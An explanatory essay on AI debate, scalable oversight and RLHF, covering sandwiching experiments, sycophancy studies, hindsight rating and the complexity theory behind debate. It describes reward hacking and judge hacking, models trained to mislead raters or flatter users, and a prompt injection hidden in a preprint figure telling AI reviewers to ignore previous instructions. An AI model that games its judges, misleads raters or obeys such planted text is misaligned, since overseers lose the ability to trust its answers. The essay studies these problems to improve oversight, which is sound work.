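# Debate and human feedback: how people can judge AI arguments they cannot check

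## What does it mean to judge a claim one cannot check?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they cannot answer or check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one, and each earns a reward if the judge sides with it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced the idea in 2018. Related methods include one-sided advice, AI critics that look for flaws, and interactive proofs from computer science. All of these methods assume that someone who cannot establish whether a claim is true may still be able to judge an argument about it.

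Mathematicians were in roughly this position in October 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied proofs of about 42% of the main results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen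 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

How a reader can judge one of these manuscripts depends on the manuscript and the reader. If there is a Lean version, the reader can run the program to see whether Lean accepts the proof, without having to understand the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the text, and a Lean check doesn't show whether the result is new or important.

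Without a Lean version, a specialist can usually check only parts of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified. The article also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but worries about the more than half that lack a Lean check. Finding even a fault as small as a sign error can mean reading the whole proof, though confirming it may take only a minute once somebody points it out.

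For other claims, a reader can only weigh what others say. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. She also asked ChatGPT about at least one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Two AI systems thus disagreed about a theorem, and neither had to respond to the other. A layperson cannot settle that disagreement by checking the mathematics. Even experts have to rely on what others say about how the results were produced. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* relays Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until others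 can use the model and replicate the work.

### The terms, on one small example

Suppose an AI system submits a forty-page proof to a journal editor who has a mathematics degree but does not know the field. On page 31, a plus sign appears where there should be a minus, and the theorem fails because of it. The editor has to decide whether the proof is sound.

The editor is the *judge*, the person or weaker AI model that gives the verdict. The *protocol* is the fixed set of rules for who argues, who sees what, who decides and who gets a reward. The simplest protocol is rating, in which the editor reads the proof and gives it a mark. A company that collects many such marks and trains the model to produce what the raters prefer is using *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. When an AI model gives the marks instead, the same training is called RLAIF.

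Both can go wrong through *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing the intended task better. If the reward depends on a Lean check, a model could state and prove something trivial in Lean, then attach it to a manuscript that claims far more. The checker would make no mistake, but the reward would go up without the manuscript's claims being proved. *Judge hacking* is reward hacking that exploits errors in the judge's verdicts. If an editor tends to skip any step that begins "a routine calculation shows", a model rewarded by that editor will learn to introduce its weak steps with that phrase.

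People already try something similar on AI judges. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that the sleuth Nick Brown had found an instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny type and the exact colour of the graph, for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and deliver a good review. A human reviewer would hardly have noticed the text, let alone obeyed it, so a judge's weaknesses depend a good deal on the kind of judge.

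An AI system could help the editor in three ways. In *consultancy*, one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, typically the wrong one in half of cases, and the editor may ask it questions. An adviser assigned to defend the proof will talk fluently about pages 1 to 30, and the editor has to think to ask about page 31. In *debate*, a second AI system is rewarded for convincing the editor that the proof is unsound. Its best move is to quote the line with the wrong sign, because the editor can check one line. A *critic* also looks for the flaw and reports it, but no opponent responds to it.

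In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described a version of debate in which the debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. A listener objected that science works without this, since in peer review an author defends what she believes and the reviewer plays devil's advocate without having to defend a falsehood. Bowman replied that peer review works because people can mostly assume the author means what she says, and nobody should assume that about a language model. He thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison, because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect. His reply seems right, but this protocol still deliberately rewards some false arguments, so it needs a judge who can cope with them.

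*Scalable oversight* is the general term for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do or check unaided. To count as scalable, according to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the supervision has to stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack or is trying to mislead them.

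### Accepting an answer and training a model

The journal may use the editor's verdict to accept or reject this one proof, or a company may use it as a reward to train the next version of the model. Mistakes matter much more in the second use, though people often discuss protocols as if the two were the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that the editor wrongly passes 5% of flawed proofs written in an ordinary style, but 60% of those that hide the bad step behind "a routine calculation shows". If one flawed proof in fifty uses the phrase, the editor's error rate on flawed proofs is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 6%. A journal might accept that. But a flawed proof with the phrase is rewarded twelve times as often as one without it, so each round of training makes the phrase more common. Once every flawed proof uses it, the error rate is 60%, even though the editor is as careful as before.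 Experiments with human raters suggest that this can happen in practice.

The pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. If the errors were spread evenly across all styles of flawed proof, training would not favor any one style, and the main effect would be slower learning. An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the error rate afterwards, because training pushes the model toward the arguments the judge is worst at evaluating.

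Mistakes in training are also harder to undo. OpenAI could attach a notice to each of its three withdrawn manuscripts, but a mistaken reward has already changed the model's parameters, along with thousands of correct rewards, and can affect answers to questions that no judge will ever see.

In Bowman's version of debate, the judge can stay at 50–50 even when one side has plainly argued better, if that side has not made a complete case. He was content for many debates to end that way as long as the confident verdicts were right. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer can accept this, but it is more awkward for training, because a 50–50 verdict favours neither debater and so gives no direction for improvement. Debate's proponents intend the verdict both to answer the question and to reward the debaters, so debate has to meet the stricter standard that training requires.

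### Testing a protocol on questions with known answers

It is hard to test whether people can judge claims they cannot check. Someone must know the right answer to tell whether the judge reached it, but then the supervisor could simply have asked that person. The usual solution is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into an experiment the following year. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts mark the result only at the end.

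In the invented case, the researchers would choose a proof with a flaw that a specialist already knows, then see whether the editor finds it with the AI system's help but without the specialist's. As her own example, Cotra asked whether people with no medical training, and no access to clinicians or medical texts, could get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

The design has two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it does the task properly. In the outer loop, experts compare it with a model they supervised themselves, and researchers repeat the cycle with better methods. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without experts checking the result, because people will need such a method when there are no experts to ask.

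Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had answer keys, and they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the whole story. Five people worked on each task, and each answered 100 questions with a chat assistant's help and then 100 different ones alone. The protocol was very simple, with no opponent or critic.

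| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone, even though the model was often wrong. The participants' notes help explain how. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They cleared the conversation and asked again, or asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. Much of this amounts to breaking a claim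 they could not check into smaller claims they could check.

The result is encouraging, but with some large reservations. Each group had five members, and the researchers left one out of each because that person, working alone, had outscored the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The exclusion makes sense because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model on their own, but it leaves four judges per task and removes people whom the assistant might not have helped. Participants' confidence is a bigger worry. Access to the model raised their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. On the 84 questions where the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time, so someone who acted only on the most confident verdicts would still have been wrong on nearly one question in five.

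Sandwiching is good for comparing protocols. Researchers can establish that one protocol gets more right answers than another from the same judges and the same model, and they can count the confident mistakes, which nobody can do on a question that is truly open. The method is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who commission software but cannot review the code, and measures success by how close their supervision comes to an expert's. Failures are harder to interpret. When Bowman's group at New York University first tested debate, they used human debaters because the language models of the time were not reliable enough. A poor result with such models might have reflected their weakness as debaters more than any flaw in debate itself.

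Sandwiching can only test judges on questions that some human expert can settle. The questions that matter most for scalable oversight may differ from these in exactly the way that makes the judge fail. Bowman planned to train judges on many subjects where the answers are known and then test them on a harder, more alien one, but he called it "a big open question" whether the skill would carry over. He also pointed out that the simplest argument for a correct answer might be too complex for any human judge, in which case this form of debate would not work. Sandwiching also needs experts who are still ahead of the model, so the room for testing shrinks as models improve. The October manuscripts suggest that little room is left in parts of mathematics, where the experts themselves expect to need a long time to decide what is right.

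The 2022 experiment has other limitations. It used participants' verdicts only to accept answers, not to train the model, so participants never faced a system that had adapted to their mistakes. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn which tactics worked. Supervisors won't have those answers for open questions. Finally, the assistant was not trying to deceive anyone. Bowman and colleagues note that debate is a tougher test than plain chat in this respect, because even a normally helpful model has to argue as well as it can for a wrong answer when assigned that side.

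Sandwiching also relies on the expert's answer being right. That is a reasonable assumption for chemistry or a proof. But on a moral question, an expert and a layperson may disagree without either being mistaken, so closing the gap between them may not be progress.

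## What goes wrong when people simply rate the answers?

RLHF uses people's ratings to train a language model in three steps. First, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Next, the company uses those choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a single number, so that the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one a rater would prefer. Finally, the company trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers. The reward model scores the answers in this last step because having people score them all would be too slow and expensive.

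The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. In the last step, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(β·r(y)), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

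Correctness doesn't appear in either formula. It affects training only if raters tend to prefer correct answers, which they can do only when they can tell which answers are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. If training raises only the score, developers will usually notice, because the answers look bad to readers. It is more dangerous when human approval rises with the score while correctness stays the same, because the people who check the model will also think it has improved.

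### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. Now suppose training leaves accuracy at 50% but makes the wrong answers more convincing, so raters approve 64% of them. The overall approval rate rises to 77%.

A developer who saw that rise would probably conclude that the model had got better. If the raters were as good at spotting wrong answers as before, 77% approval would mean that accuracy had risen to 74%, since 0.74 × 90% + 0.26 × 40% = 77%. The developer cannot tell from the approval figure alone whether accuracy rose by 24 points or not at all. Approval has also become a worse guide to any single answer, since 69% of approved answers were right before training and only 58% are right afterwards.

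People's ratings contain many random errors. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), identical content received scores across the whole scale in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Hiring more raters and averaging their scores would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

### An experiment with real raters

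Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces this pattern with real people, using two tasks with known answers. The first was QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories, cut down to two answer options per question. The model picked an option and argued for it, and a rater with access to the story had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. The 35 story raters were native English speakers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The ten programming raters were students with Python experience.

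The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and far behind current systems. For the stories, Wen and colleagues trained with two different reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

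Training raised approval by 6.0 points with the QuALITY reward, 9.4 with the Chatbot Arena reward and 14.3 on programming, while correctness barely changed. The raters also became worse at judging answers. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer that a rater accepted. False positives are counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Raters' accuracy before, % | After, % | False positives before, % | After, % |
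|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, QuALITY reward | 57.1 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | 59.2 | 51.8 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 68.7 | 54.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

With the QuALITY reward, raters did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

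The raters' comments and the model's answers suggest why raters accepted wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test that raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a rater tried.

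Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model for correctness itself. Accuracy improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning in general.

### Doubts about the experiment

For a while this looked like the clearest evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) then found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story. As a result, the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only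 reward arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and made the model argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept their other changes, the model learned very little, and the reward hacking did not return. So the original result depends on details of the setup. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming task, or rerun the other reward model. They did find milder cuts in the programming task, affecting roughly a third of the problems, and a limit on program length that may have encouraged dense code.

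Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest labs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a rater with no time to read it. The second point has some merit, because scalable oversight is about judges who can't check the source, but it doesn't justify cutting the model's own copy of the story. People worry about a model that knows more than its judge, whereas this model trained on a fragment of each story while the human raters had all of it.

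The human results still show that answers optimised against an uninformed reward model can fool attentive people, but they are a poor estimate of how often normal RLHF produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues think the general risk is real but the reported effects are probably much too large.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared models before and after RLHF on several sets of prompts. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On political questions, vague hedging phrases became about 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric about 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, each rose by around 4%. In a shopping task, all four became substantially more common. Readers can easily approve of answers with these faults, since none of the faults requires an outright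 false statement.

### When raters reward agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. It matters for oversight because the model may confirm a rater's existing mistake. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

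The standard explanation for sycophancy is that raters like agreement and RLHF trains models to agree more. The main evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

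Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. With weak optimisation, agreement with false beliefs increases if answers that agree with them get a higher average reward than answers that correct them. Even a small gap can have a large effect if the optimisation is strong enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 52.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. The original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. At an optimisation strength of β = 10, training multiplies those odds by e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, and the model then agrees 40% of the time. At β = 20, with the same rater preference, it agrees 65% of the time.

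Their analysis also identifies cases where this doesn't happen. If the original model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, there is almost nothing to amplify. Conversely, answers that correct the user may earn more on average, but if a few agreeing answers earn exceptionally high rewards, strong optimisation will favour those few. In their experiments, agreeing answers often earned higher rewards than correcting ones. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. Checking that this works still requires someone who knows which of the users' beliefs are false.

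In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly raters prefer agreement in three sets of human comparisons, separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers tied on agreeableness. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

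The datasets differed most where agreeing with the user does harm. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Human judges' taste for flattery therefore varies, and it seems to depend on who they are and the protocol they follow. However, the datasets also contain different prompts, which makes the causes hard to separate.

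Much sycophancy seems to appear before any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at every stage of their training on three measures of sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model, Tülu 3, became more likely to echo users' opinions (from 84.8% to 92.0%) but less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected (from 50.9% to 45.1%).

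These results don't rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. The models have at most eight billion parameters, and their developers used direct preference optimization or a close variant, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have influenced the smaller models through those answers, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot trace. They also found that the preferred answers in the training data were, on average, slightly more sycophantic by their internal measure than the rejected ones. That fits the account by Shapira and colleagues, in which rating amplifies a tendency already present in the model, by an amount that depends on the raters and the strength of the optimization. Better ratings alone would therefore probably not remove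 sycophancy.

Questioning a sycophantic model doesn't necessarily help either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed the answer in 4–11% of cases, although the question contains no new information. A judge who sees a model change its answer cannot tell whether it has found an error or is just deferring to the questioner.

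### Rating after the consequences are known

One reply is that raters judge too early. A customer may be happy with a shop assistant's advice about a television, then be disappointed when it arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHS* that raters who judge advice on the spot are predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort that prediction. Training on these ratings then rewards a chatbot for making customers too optimistic.

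Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects the rating later. In the main test, a customer wants a television with a feature such as 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the full product details. The customer asks questions and decides whether to buy. In ordinary RLHF, the rating comes at that point. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K, and the evaluator then compares the two conversations. The rest of the training is the same.

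This can help even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as the chatbot's claims cannot influence the simulated facts. If the simulator's prompt leaves out the conversation, falsely saying that a television has 8K does not give the simulated television 8K, so the claim no longer raises the chatbot's reward. The simulator's mistakes may add errors to the ratings, but the chatbot cannot increase its reward by causing them.

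During training, another language model played both the customer and the evaluator. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, the same divergence as in the invented example above. With hindsight ratings, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary RLHF and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, the rating for ordinary RLHF fell to 2.65, while the rating for the hindsight version was 3.71. People regretted their decision 64% of the time with ordinary RLHF and 23% of the time with the hindsight version. On a scale where a wrong purchase counts as −1 and the cheapest suitable one as 1, purchases averaged −0.16 with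 ordinary RLHF and 0.43 with the hindsight version.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, at least for advice that leads to a quick and clear result. The shopping task is unusually favourable, though, because whether customers got what they wanted can be checked against a table of product features. Even there, people who decided not to buy received no further information before giving their second rating, so someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would have had no reason to mark it down.

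Other consequences appear too late for raters to consider. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) discusses possible long-term harm from AI use to people's thinking, relationships, emotional well-being and sense of agency. Such harm could take years to appear, and it would then be hard to tell which answers had caused it. Simulation could avoid this wait only if the simulator could already predict such effects reliably. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

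Another option is to use real outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict events using only information from before a cutoff date, then rewards it according to what happened. Because the events are already in the past, developers don't have to wait for them. The outcome also provides evidence that no rater had at the time. But this only works for questions that a later event settles.

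If a journal publishes the forty-page proof with a wrong sign on page 31, the error may have no visible consequence for years, or ever. The few readers may trust the theorem without checking it. A simulator could predict that a specialist will eventually find the error, but only if it could already detect that the proof contains one, and then the editor could have used the simulator to check the proof before publication. Similarly, if no attacker has yet tried to exploit a security hole in a program, every outcome so far suggests that the program works. Hindsight can't help a judge evaluate claims like these, so any help has to come while the judge is still deciding.

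## How is debate meant to let a weak judge reach the right verdict?

Debate gives the journal editor an opponent who earns a reward for pointing to page 31. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
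4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither can profit by helping the other.

One example is a question about the best place for a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

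The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows a single branch of it. If both debaters always make their best move, that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game can guess that the winner is the better player, even without understanding the moves. This only works if debaters keep to their line of argument. If Alice answers the point about Bali's weather by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

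Unlike the versions that assign sides, this one doesn't require anyone to lie. A debater may even argue that the question is too hard to settle, and win by showing why. Researchers who test debate usually make one side lie anyway, to measure whether lying helps a debater win.

To save judges' time, Irving and colleagues suggest letting a reward model trained on human verdicts judge most debates. Once the debaters are trained, a developer could ask one for its answer and skip the debate. No opponent would be there to correct that answer, so the training debates must already have made the debater honest.

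### Why honesty might be the winning strategy

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Whether debaters learn to be honest depends on how often the truth beats the best available lie. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the truth wins 70% of the time on some question, and that two debaters with the same strategy each win half their debates. Against an honest opponent, a debater wins 50% of the time by telling the truth and 30% by lying. Against a liar, the figures are 70% and 50%. Honesty is better in both cases, so both debaters should learn it, even though the judge sides with the liar 30%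 of the time when only one debater is honest. But if the truth beats the best lie only 45% of the time, lying is better in both cases, so a fairly small change in the judge can lead both debaters to learn to lie.

The central claim can hold even if lies are easy to invent, as long as refuting them is easier. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the assumption slightly differently, saying that telling the truth is easier than lying. It asks whether this holds for statements that aren't easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

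Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, and each may reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked. Suppose Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's story has to fit the rest of the photograph, because Alice can refute it by revealing a single pixel that doesn't match.

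In informal games, the honest player usually won. However, OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentions that the players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie. An AI system may find it much easier, so these games could overstate the advantage of honesty.

### A false total of 1,024 numbers

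The strongest argument for debate uses repeated halving. Irving and colleagues explain it with prime numbers, but a sum is a simpler example.

Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments, each under £100. The judge can add two numbers and look up one payment, but has no time to add up the whole ledger. Alice claims the total is £51,400, when it is £51,300. Bob disputes it, so Alice has to state the totals of the first 512 payments and the last 512. The judge checks that these two figures add up to £51,400. Bob then picks the half whose total he disputes, Alice states the totals of its two halves, and so on.

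| Round | Payments Bob disputes | Alice's total, £ | True total, £ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,024 | 51,400 | 51,300 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 25,810 | 25,710 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 12,900 | 12,840 |
| 3 | 641–768 | 6,515 | 6,455 |
| 4 | 705–768 | 3,250 | 3,190 |
| 5 | 737–768 | 1,682 | 1,622 |
| 6 | 737–752 | 850 | 790 |
| 7 | 737–744 | 471 | 411 |
| 8 | 741–744 | 258 | 198 |
| 9 | 741–742 | 155 | 95 |
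| 10 | 742 | 91 | 31 |

The judge never sees the last column. After ten rounds, Alice is committed to saying that payment 742 was £91. The judge looks it up, finds £31, and gives Bob the win.

Alice could not have avoided this by splitting the numbers differently. If her two halves add up to her total, their errors must add up to the total's £100 error, so at least one half must be wrong. She can put the whole error in one half, as in round 1, or spread it over both, as in round 2, where £40 of it goes into the half that Bob leaves alone. She can also make one half too high and the other too low. If she gives the correct figure for both halves, they add up to £51,300, and the judge sees that the addition is wrong. The same reasoning applies in every round, so a false total always leads to a faulty addition or a false claim about a single payment.

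If Alice's total is correct and she gives correct figures throughout, Bob has no false half to choose and the last payment will match the ledger. But if she gets the total right and makes one half £50 too high and the other £50 too low, Bob can win against a true claim.

The judge does ten additions instead of 1,023 and looks up one payment. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round, so about a million payments would take twenty rounds.

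This saving depends on Bob knowing in every round which half is wrong, so in practice he needs the ledger and the ability to add it up. If he only guessed, and Alice kept the whole error in one half each time, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of following it through all ten rounds. If he chose correctly 90% of the time, he would succeed in 35% of debates, and at 99% he would succeed in 90%. He also needs a reason to expose the error, which the opposite rewards give him. Finally, the ledger must be something neither debater can alter. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which debaters cannot usefully argue about if the judge never sees the coin.

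Many arguments don't divide as neatly as a sum. A historian may build a case from dozens of weak clues and reach the wrong conclusion by giving some of them too much weight, even if every clue is genuine. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, but they note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

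Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose the debaters disagree about the outcome of a simulation in which every step involves some luck. Alice can describe a run where each step is plausible but the combined result is extremely unlikely. Halving the run will never uncover an impossible step. Another problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a step is false but even a capable Bob cannot tell which one.

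### What complexity theory contributes

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. To apply it to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time).

The questions that such a program can answer alone form the class P. If an adviser can also give it a proof to check, it can answer the questions in NP. For example, finding a wedding seating plan that keeps all the feuding relatives apart may be very hard, but checking a finished plan is quick.

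A single proof is less useful for showing that something is the best. Alice can prove that Alaska has good points, but she would have to compare it with every other destination to prove that nowhere is better. In a debate, Bob has to name somewhere better, so the judge compares only two places.

To write this difference in symbols, let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, with 1 meaning yes. An adviser's proof x settles questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1". A debate with one reply settles questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

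If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can correctly decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE includes working out who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a limit on its length, and counting the primes below 2^100. That count covers about 10^30 numbers, but the halving method narrows them to a single one in 100 rounds.

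An opponent is useful even though a single adviser can also reach PSPACE if the judge can question it over many rounds. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the single-adviser result needs a mathematically exact description of what the judge is checking. The result does not hold if the check relies on a *black box*, something that gives answers but whose workings nobody can write out. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, and competing debaters can still help a judge who relies on one.

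The theory also suggests that the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one step. The judge reads Bob's choice and the few values involved in that step, which comes to at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s elementary steps. They give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. That is at the low end, but their formula still gives only about 43 bits for a computation with a trillion steps. They leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

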